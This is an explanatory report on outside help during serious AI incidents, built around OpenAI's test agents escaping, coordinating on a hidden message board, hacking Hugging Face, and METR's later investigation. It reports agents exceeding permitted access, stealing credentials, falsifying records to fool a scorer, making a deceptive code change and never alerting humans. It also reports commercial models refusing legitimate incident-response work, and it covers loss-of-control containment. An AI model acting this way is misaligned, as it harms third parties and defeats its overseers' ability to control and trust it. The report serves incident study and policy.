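# Accepting outside emergency help during a serious AI incident

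## What is outside help in an AI emergency, and why might a lab need it?

An AI lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that develops the most capable AI models. Like an oil company or a nuclear plant, a lab can have an accident that its own staff cannot stop. Outside help is the people, tools, computing power, information or authority to act that the lab then gets from a body it does not run. The organisation or state that asks for help is the requester, and the one that gives it is the helper. Governments can be requesters too, since an AI emergency may be too big for one state to handle.

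A serious AI incident is an event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse, theft or uncontrolled action causes or threatens large harm and needs an urgent response. In July 2026, for instance, OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If thieves copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, they can run it themselves, and the lab cannot switch their copy off. If thousands of criminals use a lab's model to attack hospitals and banks, the lab can close their accounts but cannot repair the victims' computers.

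None of these has to become a disaster to count as an emergency. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) reserve "catastrophe" for events with at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. The Hugging Face break-in fell far below that threshold, but it still needed an urgent response because nobody knew at first how far the intruder would get.

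### What an outsider can add at each step

Incident response means containing, diagnosing and recovering from an incident once someone has found it. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the standard American guidance. According to the guidance, when the previous edition appeared in 2012, a company's own team did nearly all of this work and usually finished within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months and involves contractors, cloud companies, business partners and the police. The guidance concerns ordinary cyberattacks, but its steps apply reasonably well to AI incidents.

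Outsiders can help detect an incident, and the victim may notice it before the lab does. Nelson and colleagues advise every organisation to keep a channel open for strangers who report that one of its machines is attacking them, and to take such reports seriously. Cloud and security companies can also spot trouble early because they compare events across many customers. In July, Hugging Face and OpenAI each had only part of the information. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the intruder's movements in detail but didn't name the model behind them, which only OpenAI could identify.

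**Containing** an incident means stopping it from spreading. A lab can shut down its own servers, but it has no power over someone else's cloud region or a national network. Nelson and colleagues suggest authorising internet and cloud providers in advance to act on the organisation's behalf, automatically for some kinds of attack. Only a government has the authority to act where private contracts don't apply.

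**Diagnosing** an incident means working out what happened and why. Responders usually run short of skilled people and evidence. Forensic specialists reconstruct an intruder's path from logs, many of which the victim holds. Computing power can also run short, because a lab that has shut down its clusters to stop an incident can't use them to study it.

The lab may also lack a model it can trust. If its own model caused the incident, using it to analyse the evidence is risky. A rival's model may be free of the fault, though models built in similar ways may share it. Hugging Face had a different problem. Commercial models refused to analyse its log of more than 17,000 events because the log was full of real attack commands. The company instead ran an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its weights, on its own hardware.

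During recovery, staff restore systems from clean backups, change passwords and close security holes, some of which only an outside software vendor can fix. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) argues that responders must both contain an AI system and neutralise it before they reconnect anything. Otherwise, reconnecting could restart the incident. In a hypothetical case, a capable system might have scattered copies of its weights across consumer devices and left a program to reassemble them once the networks came back. Recovery could then depend on device makers and network operators who had no part in the first step of the response.

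### When a lab can no longer manage alone

Gruetzemacher is concerned with loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside its operators' control and they cannot readily stop it. The paper uses a narrower definition from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which covers only cases where regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible". For cases where regaining control is costly but possible, Gruetzemacher proposes three classes of severity, based on how much critical infrastructure it is worth restricting to stop the system. The measures taken also depend on whether the AI is working against its operators or has become part of something too fast and complex for people to oversee.

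| Class | What the incident justifies | If the AI resists | If it is an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No significant limits on critical infrastructure | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using other AI against it | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, human checkpoints |
| 1 | Significant limits on critical infrastructure | Splitting or shutting networks, denying computing power, coordinated international action | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting national networks, emergency controls on computing power |
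| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Shutting down power and production, at catastrophic cost | Shutdowns across several countries, separating infrastructure at borders |

Gruetzemacher's Class 0 includes events that developers can easily stop "without external assistance" and extends to those that require closing a single data centre. The measures needed from Class 1 onwards are beyond any lab's power. An incident that has spread beyond one data centre has probably reached many places, so Gruetzemacher expects the required restrictions to increase suddenly. A lab that needed no outside help could then need a government's help within hours, leaving no time to negotiate terms.

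The classes are less useful for deciding when to call a rival or an expert, because they measure damage to infrastructure, and a lab can need help long before anyone considers cutting off the internet. The July break-in would rank as Class 0, since neither company reported shutting down a shared network or a cloud region. Yet it took two companies and several outside advisers to work out what had happened.

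### Sharing, reporting and responding

People in AI policy often use "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response" interchangeably. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which leading labs share safety and security information, tried to distinguish them in its May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*.

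Information sharing, in the Forum's sense, is the continual exchange of findings about threats among labs, researchers and governments, mostly by choice and before anything has gone wrong. In incident reporting, a company tells an authority about a specific event, usually because a law requires it. Incident response is the work of containing and repairing the damage in real time, under pressure.

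According to the Frontier Model Forum, the affected developer's own technical, legal and security teams lead the response. The Forum's list of possible outside support includes lawyers, forensic and technical consultants who look for the root cause, and security contractors who check whether an attacker is involved. For serious cases, the list also includes government agencies or sector-specific bodies. It does not include rival labs, although the Forum itself is made up of rival labs. The Forum says companies cope better if they have tested their procedures and already know the outsiders they will need.

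The brief also warns that a duty to report incidents does not create the ability to deal with them. The Forum's members are the companies that would have to report, so they have an interest in saying this, but the point is sound. California's rule requiring labs to report the most dangerous incidents within 24 hours gives the state early notice. Zhang and colleagues write that the rule enables the state to mount a rapid emergency response, but that response would also require engineers, whom the rule does not provide.

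Help also differs from three other things that outsiders do after an incident. One is investigation, which establishes what happened, often for the public. OpenAI (2026) says that it worked with the security company CrowdStrike from the early days of the July response to check its understanding of what the models had done, which is help with diagnosis. OpenAI separately arranged for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and investigates their behaviour, to assess how the models had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on August 26, almost six weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, and stopping the agents did not depend on it.

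An outside helper acts within limits that the lab requesting help has accepted. Nelson and colleagues want a contract to spell out those limits, including which decisions the helper may make alone. A regulator, by contrast, checks whether the lab broke the rules and can punish it if it did. In a takeover, a government gives the orders and the lab carries them out. The practical way to tell these roles apart is to ask who directs the work. But one government agency may be able to fill all three roles, and a lab that invites it in as a helper cannot be sure it will remain one.

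### Who could help, and why a lab might not ask

Rival labs have the scarcest resources: engineers who understand the most capable models, large computing clusters, and models of their own. Nelson and colleagues describe how peers in ordinary cybersecurity, with no authority over each other, pool resources against a common attack. When organizations agree in advance to do this in emergencies, the arrangement is called mutual aid. It usually rests on a standing agreement, a contract or treaty that sets out how members ask for help and who directs, protects and pays the helpers.

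Independent experts include commercial security firms and nonprofits such as METR. They may know less about a particular model than a rival would, but they don't compete with the lab for customers.

The lab's own government can bring legal powers and intelligence that no company has. In the United States, the main technical contact is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists incident response among three capacities the federal government needs to build. CNAS (2025) finds that the administration's AI Action Plan leaves open questions about who would have the authority to act.

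A lab may need help from foreign states because servers, victims or stolen weights may be in another country. Chatham House, the British foreign-policy institute, recommends that international organisations prepare crisis tools they can use without waiting for states to agree. It gives the example of the Financial Stability Board, whose existing crisis arrangements could extend to a financial shock caused by AI.

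Three barriers hinder all four. The first is secrecy, because a helper who can see enough to be useful may also see the model weights, the training methods or a state's security secrets. The second is liability, since what the lab tells a helper may turn up in a lawsuit, and the helper may face claims if it makes things worse. Legal privilege reduces the first risk by keeping certain communications with lawyers, and work done for them, out of court, and responder immunity reduces the second by protecting helpers who act in good faith. The third barrier, prestige, is harder to address through law, because customers, investors and rival governments take a request for help as a sign that the requester has lost control.

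### Plans mostly for prevention

Most planning for AI emergencies is about preventing them. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research organisation RAND, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should set off an emergency response. They also warn that containment may fail if a system has gained control of significant resources before anyone notices. Although the report is meant to cover response, only five of the twelve recommendations in its summary come under containment and mitigation, and three of those are about safer models, better security and better governance. The other two are for developers to prepare rapid containment measures and for researchers to study containment further. The report also calls for more coordination between sectors and countries, but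 does not specify who would send what to whom.

Other plans also focus more on prevention than on emergency response. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, lists emergency response as one of six measures, along with others such as monitoring and testing before release. Zhang and colleagues openly choose this focus, comparing their proposals to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. Their proposals fit the first two phases of China's four-phase emergency system, prevention and early warning, and largely leave rescue and reconstruction to others.

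This emphasis makes sense because preventing a catastrophe is better than cleaning up after one. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, accepts that prevention should still come first and asks where additional effort would do the most good. Even very reliable prevention will sometimes fail. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise treats some incidents as expected even with safeguards in place. Mengesha finds that labs' safety policies have clear triggers for holding back a dangerous model but little on how to coordinate with others once something has gone wrong. For example, there is no response protocol for a model that copies itself out of the lab and then fails to improve itself, so that nobody can tell how dangerous it is. Mengesha's economic explanation is that everyone benefits from a good response system,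 but only the few who build it pay for it.

Some of this is changing. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes current response practice as fragmented and sometimes improvised, and calls for tested playbooks and joint exercises. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses countries partly on whether their emergency plans cover AI and whether they have held exercises with AI scenarios since 2024. But even work on emergency response tends not to examine outside help. Gruetzemacher calls international coordination essential for any system that has spread across borders, and says that without it a state would have to violate other countries' sovereignty, but the paper treats geopolitics as outside its scope.

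## Who was called in after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face?

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while looking for the answers to a hacking test they were taking. Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion by July 13, but identifying the agents as OpenAI's took another week because each company had evidence the other lacked. Both companies brought in outside help, mostly to work out what had happened rather than to stop it.

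### Warnings that stayed inside OpenAI

In its technical report of August 26, OpenAI traces the trouble to May, when agents in training began leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, which OpenAI ran inside its research network to store software packages. In late May an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board, and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a security alert led responders to the message board again. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

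On July 4 the agents' heavy traffic knocked Artifactory offline. Responders found signs that an intruder had taken administrator control of it, and they cut off the agents' access. On July 6 OpenAI told JFrog, which makes Artifactory, about the flaw the agents had used. JFrog is the earliest outside helper in OpenAI's account, but OpenAI contacted it about a bug in its product, not about agents escaping. OpenAI restarted the tests on July 7, and by the next day the agents had found another route to the internet.

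According to OpenAI's summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or what the agents' communication meant. They seem to have thought they were dealing with a compromised server, so they had no reason to ask anyone for help with runaway agents. OpenAI concedes in the technical report released with the summary that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

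### Hugging Face's first helpers

The agents found working login credentials for Hugging Face accounts on July 10. They entered the company's production systems on July 11, a Saturday, and were active there until July 13. Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion, and its staff closed the security holes, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. They also changed the alert system so that a serious warning reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed their response.

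When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, it knew that an autonomous AI system was responsible, but not which model it was or who owned it. It was already working with outside forensic specialists, whom it did not name, and had reported the break-in to law enforcement. Reuters reported that Hugging Face had informed the FBI, but Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, could not establish whether or when it had, and the FBI declined to comment. Hugging Face and OpenAI identified the source between themselves four days after the disclosure.

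### How the companies made the connection

On July 17, the day after the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists this contact under July 16, based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. Neither company knew by either date that OpenAI's own agents were responsible.

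On July 19 a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research network, and responders began stopping the tests. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an account on an outside service, and they asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with a break-in to its own systems. It added that its investigation had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account.

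OpenAI learned of its role because it had warned another company about stolen passwords. It told Hugging Face on July 20 that its models were probably responsible, and told the public on July 21.

### Help for OpenAI, and from OpenAI

OpenAI credits its own responders with the emergency work. On July 20 they removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used as message boards. By July 23 OpenAI believed it had shut down every job using the family of models mainly responsible, and it had locked away their weights. On July 29 it found another version still running and shut it down.

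According to the technical report, OpenAI retained CrowdStrike and other experts to assist its outside lawyers. Companies often hire investigators this way in the hope that legal privilege will cover their work, though OpenAI does not give that as its reason. CrowdStrike helped with diagnosis and with identifying changes to OpenAI's technology and procedures. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, examined the models' behaviour separately.

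JFrog, which makes Artifactory, helped OpenAI reproduce the flaws in the software and check that the patches worked.

OpenAI itself then helped Hugging Face. In its public updates, OpenAI reports contributing to the post-mortem that Hugging Face published on July 27, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). It also admitted Hugging Face to Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that gives vetted security teams access to its models with fewer restrictions, and helped Hugging Face's staff use those models to improve their defences. By the time the two teams connected, however, Hugging Face had contained the intrusion and was already reconstructing it with an open-weight model, so the new access came too late for the first analysis but could still help with recovery and future defence.

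On July 25, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, publicly asked OpenAI for the details of the attack and for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Fortune (2026) reported that executives at other AI companies were also demanding details.

### Where the two accounts differ

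The companies' accounts are mostly consistent, but each company described the incident from what it could see. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the summary of Hugging Face's post-mortem, which differs from OpenAI's report on several points.

| | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the attack | July 9 | Credentials found on July 10, production systems entered on July 11 |
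| Attacker | "The agent" | Many agents in separate test runs, sharing what they found |
| Material accessed | Five customer datasets and some records of search queries | Also four private code repositories and credentials for internal services |
| Changes to software | Published software verified clean | An agent edited a private repository, but the change never reached a release |

The companies give different start dates because Hugging Face includes what the agents did from a staging point on another company's cloud. OpenAI also dates that activity to July 9. Their lists of stolen material differ partly because Hugging Face counted customers' content, while OpenAI included internal code. Their different descriptions of the attacker better show why they needed each other. The message board was on OpenAI's network, so Hugging Face could not see the agents dividing up the work, and from outside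 they could easily look like one intruder.

Some gaps in the public account were filled only after both companies had published. Hugging Face's post-mortem did not name the software the agents had escaped through, but OpenAI named it in an update a day later. Hugging Face also corrected its post to make clear that the cloud company Modal had not been hacked. The agents had taken over an unsecured application that one of Modal's customers was running.

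OpenAI's accounts differ on how it discovered its part in the attack. On July 21 the company wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That is true of the alert on July 19, but the technical report shows that OpenAI needed Hugging Face's reply the next day to link the activity to Hugging Face. Someone who read only the July 21 statement would think OpenAI had worked out its role unaided.

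### What earlier contact might have changed

The effect of earlier contact can only be inferred from these dates, but July 17 looks like the clearest missed chance. If the two security teams had compared technical evidence that day, OpenAI might have recognised its own server's name three days sooner, provided Hugging Face had already found the name.

By then the intrusion into Hugging Face was over, so Hugging Face would mainly have got an earlier answer and some help reading the evidence. OpenAI had more to gain, because its agents kept attacking its own research network until July 19, when they gained administrator control of a cluster of machines. That day, agents running on a different unreleased model also regained control of Artifactory, using key material left over from the earlier attacks. If OpenAI had made the connection on July 17 and stopped the tests then, it could probably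 have prevented both.

OpenAI might have helped Hugging Face more by contacting it in May. On May 26, OpenAI's agents found six Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online, used them to create a repository, and set up a small application on the platform. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity was connected to the July break-in. But if OpenAI had noticed it and warned Hugging Face, Hugging Face could have searched its site for other exposed credentials. The 14 credentials that an agent found on July 10 were in a public dataset on Hugging Face, although OpenAI does not say how long they had been there.

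An emergency contact at each company would not have been enough in May or June, because the people at OpenAI who would have used it did not know they had anything to report. It could have helped more after July 13, when Hugging Face knew it had a problem but did not know who was responsible. Hugging Face could have sent the major labs a short list of server and account names and asked each to check its own records. OpenAI would then have had a reason to check before its own alarm went off.

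### Why the commercial models refused

Hugging Face's July 16 disclosure did not name the commercial models that had refused to analyse its log. Citing the later post-mortem, Forlini reports that they were Anthropic's Opus and Fable models and that they refused "a large part of that work".

The providers' safety filters check whether a request could help someone carry out an attack. The attack commands in a log look the same whether an intruder or the victim submits them. Anthropic describes cybersecurity as particularly hard to safeguard because the same capabilities can serve harmless and harmful purposes.

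Anthropic counts incident response as a harmless use. But according to SecurityBrief UK, Anthropic's Fable 5 model has a wider "safety margin" than earlier ones and can block a harmless request if the filters cannot clearly establish that it is safe. The filters therefore seem to have blocked Hugging Face's work even though Anthropic considers that kind of work acceptable.

Anthropic had recent reasons for caution. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) recounts that in June the Trump administration used export controls to block distribution of Fable 5 and a related model, after reports that someone had found a way around Fable's cyber safeguards. After that, Anthropic probably considered blocking too little riskier than blocking too much.

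David Sacks, formerly the administration's AI and crypto czar, took the episode as proof that the safeguards had harmed defenders, and argued that American models should not refuse tasks that Chinese models perform. Delangue argued that a company under attack needs tools that will examine malicious code and won't flag its account. Delangue has a commercial interest in that argument because Hugging Face's business is built on open models, but other defenders have had the same trouble. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes how Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later refused another team's security requests. Hugging Face drew a narrower conclusion than Sacks, writing that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

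### What a private model protected

Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai had released on June 16. Z.ai did not have to approve the work, or even know about it. Hugging Face used the model to decipher most of the commands that the agents had disguised, and eventually reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions. Hugging Face says AI let it do in hours what would usually take days.

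GLM-5.2 was some months behind the most capable models, but it was evidently good enough for reading logs. On July 8, three days before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems, CAISI had finished an assessment that rated the model's hacking ability as similar to that of Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop tools for breaking into systems. These permissive safeguards were useful to Hugging Face, but attackers can take advantage of them too.

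Hugging Face ran the model on its own machines, so the attack data and the credentials in it never left the company. Sending the log to a commercial provider would have given another firm a copy of both. Hugging Face didn't yet know whose model had attacked it, so that firm might have been the one responsible. A provider could also have suspended Hugging Face's account halfway through the analysis.

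Hugging Face was unusually well placed to do this because hosting AI models is its business. A hospital or a small software company is less likely to have the hardware or staff to set up a large model during an attack.

### Access for verified defenders

When the break-in happened, OpenAI already had a programme that gave verified users a way round the refusals. It had launched the programme in February with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). In April it added tiers that unlock more capable tools for users who pass stricter checks, partly because security partners had complained of refusals, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). In May it began a limited release of a specialised security model, announced in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

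Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported that by June, approved security vendors could also build GPT-5.5 with trusted access into the services they sell. A victim that had hired one of these vendors could then benefit without being verified itself. Hugging Face joined the programme only after the break-in.

Anthropic has since widened its own scheme, the Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic described an earlier version that covered only its Opus and Sonnet models and required customers to let the company keep their data. That requirement would have removed one of the main benefits Hugging Face got from running a model privately.

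The version Anthropic offered by late 2026 also includes its more powerful Mythos models, starting with Mythos 5.1. One of its three tiers, Defense Access, explicitly covers incident response and malware analysis, and is open to both organisations and independent researchers. Anthropic's application instructions require applicants to supply identity details, describe their security work and attest that they have certain security controls. The company is also working to put Mythos-class models into the security products that hospitals and utilities already use, according to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

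Z.ai has become somewhat more cautious. It promoted its next model, GLM-5.3, as a tool for defenders, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai released the weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners. The delay gave those partners a head start, but attackers could also run the model once the weights were released.

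These schemes address the cause of the July refusals, because the provider knows who is asking as well as what the request contains. Defenders still need to apply before an attack, since they shouldn't spend the first hours of an emergency on identity checks and security attestations. Verification also doesn't solve the privacy problem, because a provider has to receive a log to analyse it on its own servers. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose a capable model that they can run themselves, and to have it vetted and ready before an incident.

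## Can independent experts investigate while a lab is still handling the incident?

OpenAI let three independent researchers investigate while its own investigation was still running, and they published a detailed account of the agents' behaviour four weeks later. But OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, and they needed three visits to get something close to the full record. Their investigation is good evidence about early outside help with diagnosis, but it is weak evidence about help with containment because the attack on Hugging Face had ended more than two weeks before they arrived.

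### The terms

OpenAI and METR reached their agreement on July 29, 2026, eight days after OpenAI publicly said its models were responsible. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was contracting with METR, started work at OpenAI's offices that evening. The plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back for August 5–6 and August 15–16, for six days in all.

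The agreement covered June 26 to July 13. OpenAI chose the first date because, it said, that was when a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory, and the second because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place then. Within that period METR agreed to answer seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them only for testing?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
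3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together, and how?
7. Did the hacking test they were taking, ExploitGym, contribute to the misbehaviour?

The first six resemble questions that METR had published a day earlier as a guide to investigating such incidents. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was reasonable because the test's developers estimate that 30–40% of its targets can't be broken into in the way the instructions require.

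Under the agreement, METR was not to assess whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. It didn't cover the agents' use of message boards in May or their takeover of more of OpenAI's systems after July 13.

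METR took no payment, which is its usual policy. It accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of credits. METR used those credits to analyse OpenAI's evidence, so they're less of a conflict of interest than a fee would have been.

OpenAI could redact any information that was not already public. It limited METR to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although METR's private report to the company contained more than a hundred. It also removed some details of how the main model was trained. OpenAI commented on the draft's emphasis and tone, and METR made some changes in response. In return, METR could describe the terms publicly and tell readers whether the redactions mattered. METR states at the start of its report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

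### Three visits and a growing pile of evidence

The main evidence was transcripts, each recording what one agent did and the reasoning it wrote down as it worked. On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 80, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators asked for more and got about 200 others, along with a full copy of the agents' main message board, which arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, they warned that they could not draw confident conclusions because they didn't know how complete the evidence was and had barely had time to read it.

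On August 3, METR proposed that OpenAI provide broader data, but offered to continue without it if the report could describe what was missing. OpenAI accepted that offer because assembling all the data would have taken substantially more time.

On the second visit, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and found that 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face. They searched the transcripts for the agents that had written those 15 and found only three. OpenAI searched more carefully and found six. It then repeated the exercise with a larger sample and concluded that the roughly 285 transcripts contained about 30% of the relevant activity.

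For the third visit, OpenAI expanded the set to about 1,300 transcripts by using a simple search to find the agents that had accessed the message board during the attack. When METR repeated its test on 100 random messages, it could trace 99 of them to an agent in the set.

The extra transcripts changed the report's findings as well as adding to them. The investigators could now see who had written and read each message, which let them reconstruct projects involving hundreds of agents. They discovered that agents had faked parts of their own records, a fact earlier searches had missed. They also found that a word they had taken for a stage of the agents' plan was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work.

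If METR had published after the first visit, its account would have been based on less than a third of the relevant activity, and OpenAI would have chosen which part. The test with random messages exposed the problem, and any outside investigator could repeat it with just two separate records of the same events.

According to METR, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the test was scored. Agents also worked at length on falsifying the records of their own actions to fool the scorer. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, but few held back, and METR found none that tried to alert a human.

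The investigation took up the time of people who were also handling the incident. The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, and because they could not fetch data from OpenAI's systems themselves, someone at the company had to collect it for them. OpenAI also benefited. Its own report drew partly on METR's work, according to METR, and the company had a fuller set of transcripts by mid-August than at the start of the month. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI's report ran to 37 pages and the independent one to 91. The two came out on the same day, and METR had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand, so it could not vouch for its contents.

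### Using a suspect to read the evidence

Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts in six days, since many were millions of words or word fragments long. They gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model.

At first, OpenAI's safety filters hindered the investigation, much as Anthropic's had when Hugging Face tried to analyse its log. OpenAI removed the filters for the investigators and, over the three visits, raised the amount of text they could process per minute tenfold.

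GPT-5.6 Sol wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and METR openly describes their flaws. The model once missed a large amount of data for a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. It also tended to describe events from the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding label, and the model's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators then had another AI agent review the episode, and it suggested that the first account might have overstated the problem, since the other agents had approved the change.

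METR saw no specific sign that the model lied but could not rule it out. The model had already worked with other agents on things it knew were unwanted, and reading about that cooperation might have encouraged more of it. METR says the work would have been impossible in the time available without AI. A second model from another developer could have checked a sample of the results, but OpenAI would have had to let a rival's model read its confidential transcripts. Running an open-weight model on OpenAI's own machines would have avoided that problem.

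The investigators had no access to the main model involved, an unreleased research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had blocked access to it after the incident and told them that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible way to contain the model, but it prevented the most direct test, in which an investigator puts the model back in the same situation, changes one detail and sees whether it behaves differently. Labs and investigators will probably face this conflict often, because the model that most needs studying is also the one that responders most want switched off. One answer is to allow a few supervised experiments on an isolated machine before blocking access permanently.

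### What METR had asked for

METR's July 28 proposal was much more ambitious than the agreement it signed the next day. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted labs to keep systematic records of serious misbehaviour by their agents and to let independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst cases.

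| | METR's proposal | The OpenAI investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site, with writing and editing in between |
| Records | Complete transcripts, or the means to reconstruct events | Most of the relevant activity from July 7 to July 13 |
| Staff | Interviews | Nine researchers in some depth |
| Models | Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
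| Causes | Searches of training data and, ideally, experiments that remove parts of it | Out of scope |
| Repairs | Would the developer's fixes address the cause? | Out of scope |

METR got good access to records and interviews but almost no information about causes. The proposal partly allowed for this. The Decoder reports that METR saw a place for narrower first investigations that would quickly give the public basic facts, and the August report fits that description. But it cannot replace a full investigation, because engineers need to know where in training the behaviour came from to stop it from recurring, and the public has only OpenAI's account of that.

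Anthropic later agreed to more. It had disclosed on July 30 that its Claude models had broken into outside companies' systems during tests, and in September it announced an agreement for METR to investigate. Anthropic set an initial term of eight weeks, which the two can extend, and said METR could see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic employees may share confidential information with the investigators. However, Anthropic had less to handle at once than OpenAI, because its incidents had ended well before then and nobody was still trying to stop an attack.

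Preparing for the outside investigation helped Anthropic find an incident it had overlooked. While gathering transcripts for METR in August, its staff came across a batch that their first search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. They then widened the search from about 141,000 transcripts to 481 million and found no further cases as serious.

### The case against investigation by invitation

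On September 9 Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026), a Connecticut Democrat, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to ask why the company had restricted the investigation. The letter cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the terms, provided data for only one week and limited access in other ways. Blumenthal supports a bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, that would make independent audits compulsory.

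The complaint about the single week is fair. The investigation nominally covered eighteen days, but virtually all the transcripts dated from July 7 or later. By July 19, agents had gone on to gain administrator control of a cluster of OpenAI's own machines. Outsiders have not examined that episode under this agreement, which is a more serious omission because the episode reveals more about whether a lab can keep control of its models than the theft of a few datasets does. Other critics have objected that three people were far too few.

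Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, made a broader objection in the Guardian. In passages reproduced in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, they say that, as far as they know, everyone who examined the incident did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". They argue that no government agency has both the authority and the expertise to examine it independently. Their objection would hold even if OpenAI had been generous, because another lab might be less so.

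METR had acknowledged part of this before the critics wrote, in a footnote to its August report. It said the investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage labs from inviting anyone in future, and that this affected their judgement calls while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, though they stand by their substantive conclusions. METR also acknowledged that it depends on good working relationships with the companies it studies.

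The worry about deterrence is reasonable as long as labs are free to refuse. A lab that expects harsh public criticism for partial openness may well choose to say nothing, and then nobody outside will learn about the next incident like the message board. But METR's candour also gives readers a reason for doubt, since they can't see which passages the investigators softened. An organisation that depends on a company for its next invitation is badly placed to be the only check on that company.

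So far the criticism doesn't seem to have deterred labs from working with outside evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access to the company. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early discussions with several other evaluators, including Hugging Face. That is one company, and it had an obvious interest in looking more open than OpenAI. Still, evaluators who already work inside a lab and know its systems could begin on the first day of an incident. OpenAI's investigators started eight days after its announcement, and a list of experts vetted in advance could shorten that delay too.

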